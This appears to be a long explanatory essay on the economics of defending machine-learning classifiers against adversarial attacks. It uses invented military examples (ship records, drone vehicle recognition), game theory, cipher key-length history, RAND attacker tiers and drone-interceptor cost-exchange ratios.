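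This requires the navy to know what each ship is worth to a smuggler. A loan application states the amount of the loan, but a ship's record doesn't list hidden missile parts. The navy has to guess the payoff from the size of the ship, and a smuggler could exploit this by putting the parts on a fishing boat.

### When the prices are wrong or missing

Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that their defences depend on strong assumptions about the adversary's aims, prices, budget and payoffs, but they argue that a lower bound on the adversary's costs is enough.

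The reply is correct, but the bound has to hold for all four fields, because one wrong price can undo the whole assessment. If a corrupt clerk sells new registrations for $3,000 rather than $20,000, the cheapest attack costs only $3,000, since registration alone is enough to get a ship past the model. The attack then becomes worthwhile for all three ships, and the smuggler with $9,000 can afford it.

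Against a profit-limited adversary, the defender must also avoid underestimating the payoff, and a lower bound on costs doesn't help with that. If the defender assumed very low costs and very high payoffs to be safe, the model would have to ignore most of the fields an adversary can change, and it would lose accuracy as it did on the card payments.

Images present a more basic difficulty, because the adversary pays for a whole camouflage net, not for each changed pixel. Which pixels the net changes depends on the light and the camera angle. Radar presents a similar problem, because a reflector's effect depends on its position, as in RAND's simulation.

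The army could put prices on disguises, such as netting, roof panels, mud and paint, rather than on pixel changes. It could then use a computer to add every combination to pictures of trucks and find the cheapest one that hides the truck. The search would be exhaustive only for the disguises the army had priced, and the army would still have to use real trucks to check that the edited pictures were realistic. Kireev and colleagues suggest a similar extension to models that read traffic signs, where some mistakes do far more harm than others.

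The search would need little change for text. Kireev and colleagues point out that attacks on text classifiers already use similar greedy methods. However, those attacks limit how many words the adversary may change, and changing a word costs almost nothing. A buyer would have to find the adversary's main expense elsewhere, perhaps in the number of attempts before the defender blocks the account.

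### Attack and defence as a game

The methods above calculate the adversary's choice, but the defender also chooses between an ordinary model and a robust one. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, can analyse both choices together. It needs only average costs and success rates, so it works for images as well as records.

In the game that Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues analyse in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, an attack costs *c*, brings *V* if it succeeds and incurs a penalty *F* if it fails. If it succeeds with probability *p*, attacking pays when

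*pV* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *c* > 0,

which is the same as

*p* > (*c* + *F*) / (*V* + *F*).

For the coaster, the payoff is $40,000 and the cost is $10,000. If the navy fines smugglers $20,000 for a failed attempt, an attack is profitable when it succeeds more than half the time. For the army's drone model, netting costs $5,000, a hidden truck is worth $200,000 and there is no penalty, so an attack is profitable when it succeeds more than 2.5% of the time. This assumes that the adversary has already developed the pattern and has no other way to hide the truck. Samsinger and colleagues expect the required success rate to be close to zero in practice, because attackers rarely face punishment, and a rational adversary would then attack at every opportunity.

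The defender wants to classify as many inputs correctly as possible. Let *α* be the share of inputs that are attacks, *Δ*ₐ the accuracy that the robust model loses on honest inputs, and *Δ*ᵣ the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. If the two models cost the same to run, the ordinary one is better when

*α* < *Δ*ₐ / (*Δ*ₐ + *Δ*ᵣ).

Suppose the ordinary ship model is correct for 95% of honest coasters and 30% of those with falsified records, while the robust model is correct for 85% and 70%. The robust model is 10 points less accurate on honest coasters and 40 points more accurate on the others, so the navy should use the ordinary model if fewer than 20% of the records are false.

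An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. If smugglers run fewer than 20% of the coasters, they falsify every record they can and the navy keeps the ordinary model, even though 70% of the attacks succeed. If they run more, both sides mix their choices in equilibrium. The navy uses each model half the time, which brings the smugglers' success rate to 50%, so they gain nothing from attacking. The smugglers falsify just enough records to make up 20% of the total, so the navy gains nothing by switching models.

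Samsinger and colleagues doubt that such mixtures matter much in practice, because a small change by one side makes the other abandon its mixture. They think the most important figure is the share of inputs the adversary controls. Using published results for models that classify small images, they calculate that a robust model is worth using only when attacks make up more than about 17% of inputs in one case and 10% in another.

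Those percentages are based on the assumption that missing an attack harms the defender no more than any other mistake. For the navy, a missed arms shipment would then be no worse than boarding an innocent ship. The army could reduce the problem by leaving out the many harmless pictures and counting only those of enemy vehicles, which would make *α* much larger.

Other researchers use games with different costs. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio weigh the attacker's gain against the cost of detection, and the defender's successes against false alarms. They also give an efficient way to compute every equilibrium. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Defense Game for NextG Signal Classification* (2022) applies the approach to models that identify radio signals and calculates how the equilibrium changes with the cost of an attack.

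The 2021 game gave each side only two choices. In *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024) used data on recent attacks and defences to compute the players' strategies for a wide range of costs and rewards. They found that a rational adversary may choose cheap attacks that researchers had dismissed as irrelevant in practice, such as a single alteration that works on many pictures or a quick attack that the adversary develops on a stand-in model. An army that tests its model only against the strongest known attack could therefore overlook the one an adversary would use.

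They also found that a rational defender would hide as much of its system as possible. How much secrecy helps is uncertain. It made little difference in RAND's experiment with small pictures. However, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) reports that in other tests, under more realistic conditions, attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded 33% of the time or less, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

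### When a robust model is worth its price

Raff and colleagues account for the possibility that an attack costs the defender more than an ordinary mistake, and for the expense of making the model robust. Training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on normal ones.

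Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy on honest inputs, *z* the accuracy that the robust model gives up, *L*ₙ the defender's loss from an ordinary mistake and *L*ₐ its loss from a successful attack. The robust model prevents a share *A* − *z* of the successful attacks but makes more mistakes on honest inputs. It is worth having if

*αL*ₐ(*A* − *z*) − (1 − *α*)*L*ₙ*z* > *k*,

where *k* is the extra cost of robustness per prediction.

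This is a corrected form of their condition. The published equation subtracts the robust model's losses from attacks when it should add them. It also adds the robust model's whole extra cost to losses measured per prediction. To make the units match, the buyer must divide that cost by the number of predictions the model will make before it is replaced.

If both kinds of mistake cost the same and robustness adds no cost, the condition reduces to *αA* > *z*. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The robust model can then lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate.

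In an example with invented figures, the army expects its model to examine a million pictures before the next replacement, and one in a thousand to show a truck with a printed pattern. The ordinary model is 95% accurate, and an ordinary mistake costs $100. The robust model is three percentage points less accurate and costs an extra $2 million. That is $2 per picture, and the additional mistakes on pictures without the pattern cost another $3. Because attacks are so rare, each dollar the army loses from a hidden truck adds only 0.092 cents per picture to the robust model's benefit. The robust model is therefore worth buying if a hidden truck costs the army more than about $5,400.

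That result depends heavily on the robust model stopping nearly every attack. The army's red team found that its pattern works half the time on the ordinary model. If it still works a quarter of the time on the robust one, the robust model prevents only 25 successful attacks in every hundred attempts, instead of 92. A hidden truck would then have to cost the army about $20,000 for the purchase to make sense.

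Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should put accuracy first and reduce the risk in other ways, such as retraining regularly or restricting who can use the model. They make an exception for governments, because hostile states have the resources to try many methods at once. Their formula is therefore more useful to a military buyer than their general advice.

The share of attacks, *α*, is the hardest of these figures to know. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's predictions to set an upper limit on it. If analysts check 3,000 random pictures and find no disguised truck, the army can be about 95% confident that fewer than one picture in a thousand contains one, provided the analysts would recognise the disguise. This limit applies only to the period they checked. Raff and colleagues treat *α* as fixed, but in the game it depends on which model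 the defender uses. If an army chooses the ordinary model because attacks are rare, attacks may become more common once the adversary learns of the choice.

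## Comparing the cost with what states and armed groups can spend

A model passes the budget test, *C* > *B*, if an attack costs more than the adversary can spend, however much the adversary would gain from it. To apply the test, the army has to estimate *B* for the armed group and for the state.

### Turning an adversary into a budget

The army starts with the money each adversary has and estimates how much of it would go toward attacking this target. Suppose the armed group takes in $10 million a year and the state spends $1 billion a year on defeating enemy sensors and electronics. If each spends 5% of that on attacking the drone's model, the group has $500,000 to develop an attack and the state has $50 million. These figures are invented, like all the others in the army's case.

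The share of its budget that a state would spend on one target matters as much as the total, because each target competes with many others. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, 2024) collects some public figures on state programmes. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. North Korea allegedly invests $400 million to $800 million in cyber operations. Five per cent of the lower North Korean figure would be $20 million, ten times what the netting pattern cost to develop, so even a fairly poor state could probably afford to develop one.

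The red team spent $850,000 on five specialists for a year. Besides money, an adversary needs people with similar skills, enough time, and a way to learn about the model and test patterns on it.

| Resource | The attack needs | Armed group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $2 million | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Specialists | 5 | 1 | 60 |
| Time | 12 months | 6 months | 3 years |
| Intelligence | Details of camera and model | What it sees in the sky | Informants at the supplier |
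| Access | Trials under the drones | Its own trucks | Trucks and a captured drone |

An adversary needs enough of every resource the attack requires. If a donor gave the group another $1.5 million, it could pay for the attack but would still be short of specialists and time. A group that has never employed an engineer, for example, probably won't be able to hire five this year. The army should therefore look for the adversary's scarcest resource, which may be easier to observe than its income.

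### Setting a cipher's strength by the attacker's budget

Cryptographers were designing ciphers around attackers' budgets thirty years ago. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) worked out how long a cipher's key, a secret number, had to be to resist attackers with resources ranging from scavenged computer time to $300 million. If the cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try keys until one works, and each extra bit (binary digit) doubles the number of possible keys.

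DES, a US government encryption standard, used a 56-bit key. According to estimates based on the hardware of late 1995, an attacker with $10,000 of programmable chips would need about 18 months to find a key by search, and one with $300,000 of them would need 19 days. If the attacker spent the $300,000 on custom-made chips instead, the search would take three hours. An intelligence agency that spent $300 million could find a key in 12 seconds.

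The report also separates the initial investment from the cost of each use. A $300,000 machine with custom chips would find each DES key for $38 if its owner kept it running for three years, but an attacker who wanted only one key would still have to buy the machine. The netting pattern likewise requires an initial investment, even if it is used only once.

Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits, although an agency with $300 million could still find one in about 70 days, at a cost of $19 million per key. They judged that the payoff would rarely justify this cost, remarking that the victims "would have to be fat targets indeed". They recommended 90 bits for information that has to stay secret for 20 years, because they assumed that computing power for a given price would double every 18 months, which adds about 14 bits over that period.

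According to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a computer that broke a DES message in 56 hours in July 1998. The computer found the key after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. Trying half of them, the average, would have taken nearly five days, which is between the three hours and the 19 days that Blaze and colleagues had estimated for $300,000. A small non-profit could therefore afford to break a cipher that governments had relied on for two decades.

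Other cryptographers doubted that anyone could set key lengths this way. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* argues that an organisation's attackers are very hard to identify and their power is even harder to gauge, so a security margin based on them is virtually impossible to quantify. It instead assumes that DES was secure enough for commercial use until 1982 and extrapolates from the effort needed to break it then. The army has no such starting point because no vehicle-recognition model has a long record of resisting attacks.

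A cipher's designer also has the advantage over the army that longer keys cost almost nothing. Blaze and colleagues therefore saw little reason to match a cipher's strength to the value of the secret, and advised using the strongest level throughout. Adding five bits to a cipher's key would raise the cost of an attack from $2 million to more than $50 million, but the supplier of the vehicle model has no setting that multiplies the attacker's cost by 25.

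### Two scales for military and AI systems

Later scales cover attackers who use spies, stolen passwords and tampered equipment as well as computing power. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, sorts attackers into six tiers in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). Attackers in Tiers I and II mainly exploit known flaws, those in Tiers III and IV can discover new ones, and those in Tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in systems that are otherwise well protected. At the time, the Board placed only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, in the top two tiers.

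Nevo and colleagues instead describe five categories of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. They define each by the people, time and money available for a single operation, along with any infrastructure and access the attacker already has.

The table sets both beside the 1996 budgets. The rows match only roughly, because the scales measure different things.

| Attacker | Budget and key length, 1996 | Tier, 2013 | Operational capacity, 2024 |
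|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Up to $400: 45–50 bits | I: uses other people's code | OC1: one person, several days, $1,000 |
| Skilled individual or small firm | $10,000: 55 bits | II: writes tools for known flaws | OC2: one person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| Criminal or armed group | $300,000: 60 bits | III: finds and uses unknown flaws | OC3: ten people, several months, $1 million |
| Large organisation or capable state | $10 million: 70 bits | IV: large professional teams, criminal or state | OC4: 100 people, one year, $10 million |
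| Leading state | $300 million: 75 bits | V and VI: billions of dollars, years of work | OC5: 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The Board's billions are what an attacker must invest to operate at that level. The 1996 budgets are for equipment that the attacker can use on many messages. RAND's figures are upper limits for one operation, so they come closest to *B*, but they exclude what the attacker has already built. RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A hundred OC4 operations at $10 million each would cost $1 billion, well within the Pentagon's 2020 budget for cyber operations. So a state that could pay $1 billion to defeat one drone model would almost certainly spend much less.

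The armed group's $500,000 puts it in OC3, where RAND also places well-resourced terrorist organisations. The netting pattern costs twice the maximum budget of an OC3 operation, but an OC4 operation could easily afford it. The state's $50 million falls between OC4 and OC5.

OC3 also includes disloyal employees, who have little money but may have access to the model. If an employee of the supplier gave the armed group a copy, the group could skip paying for the intelligence, stand-in model, access and trials in the army's cost table. The remaining items would still cost $1.05 million before any bribe, about twice the group's budget.

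RAND's scale is currently used to help protect AI systems from theft. For each category, Nevo and colleagues list the security measures that would probably stop an operation of that size from stealing a model's weights, the internal values it learns in training. They designed these security levels to fit AI companies' voluntary safety policies, which often specify the attackers a model should be secure against. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the scale to theft of the methods developers use to build models. They expect a company defending itself against OC4 or OC5 might need government help.

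These studies matter to the army's calculation because a stolen copy of a model makes an attack cheaper, though they don't measure how hard the model is to fool. They also show that an attacker with a small budget can sometimes get in. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged several methods feasible even for OC1, including the use of exposed passwords and misconfigured systems. These methods exploit the defender's mistakes, so the attacker doesn't need much skill.

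Estimates for weak adversaries are probably more reliable than those for strong ones. Nevo and colleagues found that experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 could do than about OC4 and OC5. They also warn that many state operations never become public, so published cases may lead an analyst to underestimate states.

### The Defense Science Board's argument

The Pentagon had asked the Board for ways to measure how well its systems would keep working under cyber attack. A task force of 24 people spent 18 months on the study and heard more than 50 briefings. It searched companies, universities and government for a measure that could determine or predict a given system's resilience, and found none.

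The task force gave reasons why such a measure is hard to create. A few altered bits in a weapon's fire-control system can disable the weapon, while millions of altered bits elsewhere may have little effect. The owner may not know about an attack, because intruders often remain undiscovered for a year or more. No test can prove that a system is secure. The task force therefore recommended aiming for "good enough" protection. It thought the Pentagon could eventually measure outcomes, such as how long it takes to detect and recover from a successful attack.

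It then argued that protecting every military system from the most advanced attackers is "neither feasible nor affordable". Those attackers can tamper with equipment before the owner receives it. In the 1970s and 1980s, Soviet agents hid devices in 16 typewriters at American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad. The devices transmitted nearly every keystroke to a listening post, and the United States learned of them only through a tip from another country's intelligence service. Even then, recovering the machines and finding the devices took several months, with about 25 engineers working six days a week, and modern chips are far more complex than typewriters.

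The task force proposed a different response for each level of attacker:

- Good defences can stop Tiers I and II.
- Against Tiers III and IV, repairing known flaws is not enough, so the military must also limit the harm from a successful attack.
- The United States must deter Tiers V and VI by threatening to retaliate, in the most extreme case with nuclear weapons.

For the threat to be credible, some forces must keep working under the worst attack. The task force suggested isolating and protecting only as many as the mission requires, perhaps 20 aircraft from a fleet of hundreds. It estimated that securing the nuclear deterrent and these selected forces would cost more than $500 million a year and take three to five years. Improving defences against low- and mid-tier attackers would cost less than $50 million a year and take six to eighteen months.

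The task force expected deterrence to work against the top tiers because these were a few states with a great deal to lose, and because it was confident that the United States could identify who was behind a devastating attack. It did not expect to deter terrorist organisations or lone attackers, some of whom would welcome the attention, like the group that wants a propaganda video. The military therefore has to keep these weaker adversaries out.

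In the army's calculation, deterrence adds an expected punishment to the cost of attacking, so it works through the payoff test. To keep out an adversary that doesn't fear punishment, the defender must make the attack cost more than the adversary can spend, which is the budget test. The Board's argument concerns computers and networks and predates today's vehicle-recognition models, but this division doesn't depend on the technology. The division is weaker in wartime, when the threat of retaliation may add little to the cost of attacking.

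The Board also found that American defences were failing against weak attackers. Pentagon red teams used tools that anyone could download, yet they disrupted exercises so badly that the organisers typically had to start again without the cyber attack.

### What the budget test can settle

The netting pattern costs four times what the armed group can spend. This rules the group out only if no cheaper pattern exists. The army can give each test team the group's budget of $500,000, since it needs to know only whether that amount is enough. The 29 independent failures needed for 95% confidence would then cost $14.5 million, which the army might pay if it planned to put the model on every drone it owns.

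Running the same test against the state's $50 million budget would cost $1.45 billion. The test requires 29 failures, and some team would probably find a pattern long before then, since one already has for $2 million. The army therefore can't use the budget test and has to compare the attack's cost with its payoff. The model passes that comparison as long as ordinary camouflage nets work, because the printed pattern's advantage over them is $1.9 million, slightly less than it costs to develop.

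However, the state may pay less than the red team did. Nevo and colleagues point out that a state with existing infrastructure can mount one more attack for much less than the full development cost, because it reuses the same capabilities. If the state already has the intelligence, pictures, stand-in model and access in the army's table, it pays only for computing, labour and trials, which come to $1.3 million. The pattern is then worth $600,000 more than it costs the state, and the model fails.

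The group wouldn't be priced out for long either. If the cost halves at the assumed rate, the group could pay for the pattern after sixteen months, although it would still need specialists. A terrorist organisation with the full $1 million budget of an OC3 operation could afford it after eight months.

### When a state hands over the attack

These tests assume that each adversary develops its own attack. The Board warned that states might use non-state groups as proxies, giving mid-tier organisations the capabilities of a higher tier. It thought this especially likely in countries where the state is less separate from business and society than in the United States.

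Attack tools and techniques can also spread without a state's consent. The Board reported that toolkits were on sale on web forums and the black market for $40 to $4,000, and that almost anyone could use them to exploit a known flaw that the owner had not repaired. According to Nevo and colleagues, US intelligence agencies are among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In 2017, WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, claimed to have obtained a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools. Secretly modifying hardware was once the work of the Soviet intelligence services, but by 2013 criminals were routinely fitting altered card readers to cash machines.

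These cases show that tools and methods spread beyond their original owners. They don't show how often states give their best attacks to armed groups, and none involves a model that interprets images. But a printed pattern may be easier to pass on than most hacking tools, because it consists of an image file and instructions for hanging the netting.

Suppose the state develops the pattern and gives it to the armed group.

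| | Group develops the pattern | State supplies the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost to the group | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Total for one use | $2,005,000 | $5,000 |
| Total for 50 uses | $2,250,000 | $250,000 |
| Affordable with $500,000? | No | Yes |

The group's $500,000 would now pay for 100 uses, twice as many as it can expect to get before the army repairs the model. Each use still brings $38,000 more than an ordinary net, and the group has no development cost to recover. The model therefore now fails against the group, although it passed before and has not changed.

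The army also loses its best way of discouraging the attack. A higher chance of exposure could deter an adversary that had to develop the pattern, but a group that received it free would gain even from a single use. To make the group prefer ordinary nets, the army would have to reduce the pattern's success rate from 50% to below 31%.

The state may have a reason to pay for this. If it developed the pattern only for the group, the $2 million would buy 50 expected uses at $40,000 each. The state would break even if helping the group hide a truck once were worth $40,000 to it, for example because the fighting tied down the army's troops. The army therefore has to consider what the pattern is worth to the state and the group together. If it assesses each separately, it could conclude that neither would pay for the pattern and still face both using it.

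A state also has a reason to keep its best attacks to itself. The Board observed that advanced attackers usually try simple methods first, to avoid revealing their most sophisticated ones. If the state is saving the pattern for an invasion, when it could hide 300 trucks in one night, the pattern is worth $28.5 million to it. If the group used the pattern ten times before then, it would have an 18% chance of exposing it, and the state's expected loss would be about $5.2 million. The state would have to value each use at more than $500,000 to take that risk. It is more likely to share a pattern that it doesn't need, or one that it expects the army's next retraining to defeat.

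### What the group still has to provide

A finished attack still needs people to operate it, information about the target, and upkeep. The Board's Tier I attackers depend on others for the malicious code, the means of delivering it and the plan for using it, so a sponsor that supplies only the code has not supplied a working attack. The Soviet typewriter operation shows how much else an attack may need. An armed group with only the devices could have done very little with them. Soviet agents fitted the devices while they controlled the typewriters at customs checkpoints, and they needed a listening post nearby to receive the signals. They had also designed the devices for easy maintenance.

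Netting is much less demanding, but the group would still have to learn how to fit it, find out how high the drones fly and replace damaged pieces. Suppose training costs $50,000 and the other work adds $5,000 to each use. Fifty uses would then cost $550,000, so the group could afford only 45. The pattern's advantage over an ordinary net would fall from $38,000 to $33,000 per use, and the group would still choose it. The group would go back to ordinary nets only if the extra work cost more than $38,000 per use.

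Upkeep is a more serious obstacle. Once the army has retrained the model, the group needs a new pattern. It cannot develop that with one specialist and $500,000, so it would have to ask the state. If the state refuses, the group has to go back to using ordinary nets. If the state agrees, it has to pay to develop the new pattern, although probably less than it paid for the first.

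## Using cost-exchange ratios

Each repair gives the adversary a reason to develop a new pattern, which calls for another repair, so the army and the adversary may go through many rounds. The cost-exchange ratio, *R* / *C*, divides what the defender pays in one round by what the attacker pays. A ratio of 3 means that the defender pays $3 for every $1 the attacker spends. Defence planners have used ratios of this kind since the 1960s, when American analysts tried to work out whether the United States could afford to defend itself against Soviet nuclear missiles.

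### The cost of one more warhead

*Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent, 2008) describes a study that Kent led at the Pentagon in 1964, when he was an air force general. His team compared ways of limiting the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack, such as interceptor missiles, fallout shelters and strikes on Soviet missile bases. The team let the Soviet attack change in response to each American defence, because a defence looks more effective than it is if the analysis leaves out the enemy's reaction.

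As the Soviet Union added missiles, the United States would have had to spend about $2 for every Soviet dollar to keep 70% of its population alive, and probably $6 to keep 90% alive. The published report gave ratios of only 0.8 and 1.7, because the team had converted Soviet costs at the official exchange rate, which made Soviet missiles look too expensive. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, saw the corrected figures and said the United States would probably not win such a race and should instead negotiate a treaty to limit defences.

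In late 1966, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* argued against building a large system to protect cities from a Soviet attack. One version would have cost about $10 billion. Together with other measures, it might have cut American deaths in a Soviet first strike from 100 million to 15 million if the Soviet Union did not respond to the system. If the Soviet Union added 200 missiles on mobile launchers, deaths would rise to 90 million. The cost of this response depended on how many Americans Soviet leaders thought they had to be able to kill to deter an attack.

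| American deaths needed to deter | Soviet cost of offsetting $1 of US defence | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 22 million | $0.25 | 4 |
| 33 million | $0.50 | 2 |
| 44 million | $1.00 | 1 |
| 55 million | $1.25 | 0.8 |
| 66 million | $1.67 | 0.6 |

The same defence could therefore have a very bad ratio or a fairly good one, so an analyst has to decide what the attacker needs to achieve before interpreting the ratio.

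Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, turned the ratio into a test for new defences. Reagan had started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles. *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) reports that in 1985 Nitze proposed that any new defence should be effective, able to survive an attack, and "cost effective at the margin". The last condition meant that adding to the defence had to be so cheap that the other side would have "no incentive to add additional offensive capability". That May, the White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) made this official policy. Extra Soviet weapons had to cost more than the extra defence needed to defeat them, which means a ratio below one.

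"At the margin" means that the comparison covers the next unit on each side and excludes what both sides have already spent. Suppose a country has spent $10 billion on radars and can add interceptors at $1 million each, while its enemy can add missiles at $2 million each. If one interceptor stops one missile, the country can cancel any missile the enemy adds for $1 million, half of what the enemy would spend on it. Including the radars would raise the average cost to $11 million per interceptor if the country bought 1,000, but the country has already paid for the radars, whatever the enemy decides.

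This distinction caused trouble for SDI. In *Memorandum From William Tobey and Steven Steiner*, two members of Reagan's National Security Council staff described a plan for about 3,100 interceptors, most of them on satellites, at a cost of $32 billion to $60 billion. That averages $10 million to $19 million per interceptor, but the total also pays for the satellites and sensors. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger worried that, because of such fixed costs, opponents would use Nitze's criterion to defeat any first deployment. Tobey and Steiner thought his concern was legitimate but wanted to keep the criterion, because dropping it would expose SDI to the charge that it encouraged the Soviet Union to build more missiles. They advised against simply comparing the price of an interceptor with that of a warhead.

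Fixed costs still matter to a buyer that hasn't paid them yet. The marginal ratio shows whether an enemy gains by expanding its attack, but the buyer must separately decide whether the whole system is worth having.

### Interceptors and drones in 2025 and 2026

Most recent arguments about the ratio concern cheap attack drones such as the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia uses against Ukraine. *The Interceptor You Cannot Afford*, a post on MiGFlug's company blog, cites open-source estimates that a Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000. Norsk Luftvern's *Patriot Missile Defense System* (2026) reports that the PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor for the American Patriot system, costs $4.2 million in the US Army's budget documents for 2025. With storage canisters, a warranty and logistics, the price often reaches $6.25 million to $7 million.

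Other interceptors cost much less. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a price of slightly over $1 million for the AIM-9X, a missile that the NASAMS air defence system can fire. Ukraine has developed small drones that destroy other drones. Small Wars Journal (2026) puts the Merops at under $20,000, and Just Security puts the Sting at about $2,500.

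| Interceptor | Price | Ratio against a $50,000 drone | Ratio against a $20,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | $4.2 million | 84 | 210 |
| AIM-9X | About $1 million | 20 | 50 |
| Merops | Under $20,000 | Under 0.4 | Under 1 |
| Sting | About $2,500 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

These ratios assume one shot for each drone and leave out the cost of radars, launchers and crews. A defender that needs several shots pays several times the price. An American plan from 1959 called for three interceptors against each incoming missile. The Sting's maker claims 90% effectiveness, which would raise the cost of each successful interception from $2,500 to about $2,800. The maker also says it can produce the drone for as little as $1,400, according to WHMI's *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses*. That figure is a production cost reported by the seller, so it is less useful here than a purchase price.

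Comparing the price of one drone with the damage from one successful strike also makes an attack look much cheaper than it is. CSIS calculates that Russia spends roughly $350,000 on Shahed-type drones for every target it hits, which is between 7 and 17 drones at $20,000 to $50,000 each.

### Objections to the ratio

Air defence officers often object that the ratio ignores what the interceptor protects. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, by a US Army officer, argues that the price of an interceptor should be compared with the loss it prevents. An SM-3 naval interceptor costs $9 million and a destroyer $2.5 billion. At those prices, firing an SM-3 at even a cheap missile is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing the ship by more than 0.36 percentage points.

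That argument justifies a single shot, but a defender also needs enough interceptors for the next attack. Just Security reports that Lockheed Martin built about 600 of the most advanced PAC-3 missiles in a year, while Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months. At that rate, Ukraine alone would use three and a half years' production in a year. Money was probably not the main limit. At $4.2 million each, 600 missiles cost about $2.5 billion, and the US budget request for 2026 included about $40 billion for missile defence and related programmes, according to Militarnyi's *The Cost of Interception*. When factories cannot keep up, each interceptor fired at a drone leaves one fewer to use against ballistic missiles.

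The officer at the Modern War Institute agrees that using a PAC-3 against a $500 drone is unsustainable, and wants the army to buy cheaper interceptors for such targets. But he sees no cheap way to stop ballistic missiles, such as the 200 that Iran fired at Israel in one night in October 2024. If a tenth of them had reached Israeli cities, twenty 750-kilogram warheads would have exploded there.

Costlow, a former Pentagon official, objects to using Nitze's criterion as a veto. He argues that it works only if the adversary knows the ratio, wants to overcome the defence, can afford to do so, and doesn't already believe that it can get through. He also asks why critics apply it only to missile defence. An aircraft carrier costs about $13 billion, and a weapon that could sink it surely costs far less, yet the United States keeps building carriers. One could reply that a carrier can do many other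 things until someone sinks it, while an interceptor is of little use once a cheap extra warhead has cancelled it. By that reasoning, the army's model is more like the carrier, because it still finds every vehicle that lacks a working pattern.

A rich defender can put up with a bad ratio for a while. Let *B*ₐ be the attacker's budget and *B*ᵈ the defender's. The defender can pay for more rounds than the attacker if

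*R* / *C* < *B*ᵈ / *B*ₐ.

A defender with ten times the attacker's budget can afford any ratio below 10. But even a very good ratio doesn't make up for losing something the defender can't replace. A city that shoots down 99 drones with $2,500 interceptors may spend less than the attacker, but the hundredth drone may still destroy its only power station.

The ratio can also change after the defender has committed to a defence. In the 1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* predicted that new technology would reduce the cost of missile defence more than the cost of attack. In 2022 Costlow, who favours missile defence, still thought that intercepting a missile probably cost more than building and launching one. Cheap interceptors have greatly improved the ratio for defenders against drones.

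### How repairing a model differs

For the army, a round begins when the adversary starts using a pattern that works. These invented figures show what the army spends to respond to it.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Finding the pattern in unmarked pictures | $60,000 |
| Collecting new pictures | $70,000 |
| Retraining the model | $20,000 |
| Retesting it with trucks and drones | $130,000 |
| Loading it onto the fleet | $20,000 |
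| **Total** | **$300,000** |

The adversary pays $100,000 to adapt. It already has pictures, a stand-in model and experienced staff, so it only has to update the stand-in, search for a new pattern and test it. The cost-exchange ratio is 3 to 1 against the army.

As with missiles, the comparison covers only the next round, not the $2 million the adversary spent on its first pattern. The ratio also depends on which costs the army counts. Netting for fifty uses costs another $250,000, and including it would lower the ratio to about 0.86. The army leaves it out because it wants to know how many new patterns each side can pay for, and the adversary would have to buy some kind of net anyway.

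An interceptor usually destroys itself when it hits its target, so the defender has to buy another for the next drone. A repaired model can stop the same pattern any number of times, and the supplier can copy it to the whole fleet, so the repair would cost almost as much for ten drones as for a thousand. This advantage disappears if the repair requires new hardware, such as an infrared camera. At an invented price of $20,000 each, fitting cameras to 400 drones would cost $8 million. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, expects the falling cost of warfare to make it hard to add physical protection to AI systems, because the protection adds cost and weight and reduces endurance.

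The adversary can copy its work just as easily. Once the state has a new pattern, it can send the file to a dozen armed groups, each of which pays only for netting, whereas anyone who wants a second missile must build it. Repairs may also reduce a model's ordinary accuracy as they make it more robust, a side effect that interceptors don't have. After several repairs, the army might miss more undisguised trucks, and the $300,000 doesn't include that loss.

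### How many rounds each side can pay for

The army has a yearly repair budget of $30 million. Based on the earlier estimates, the armed group has a yearly budget of $500,000 and the state has $50 million.

| | Yearly budget | Cost per round | Rounds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | $30 million | $300,000 | 100 |
| Armed group | $500,000 | $100,000 | 5 |
| State | $50 million | $100,000 | 500 |

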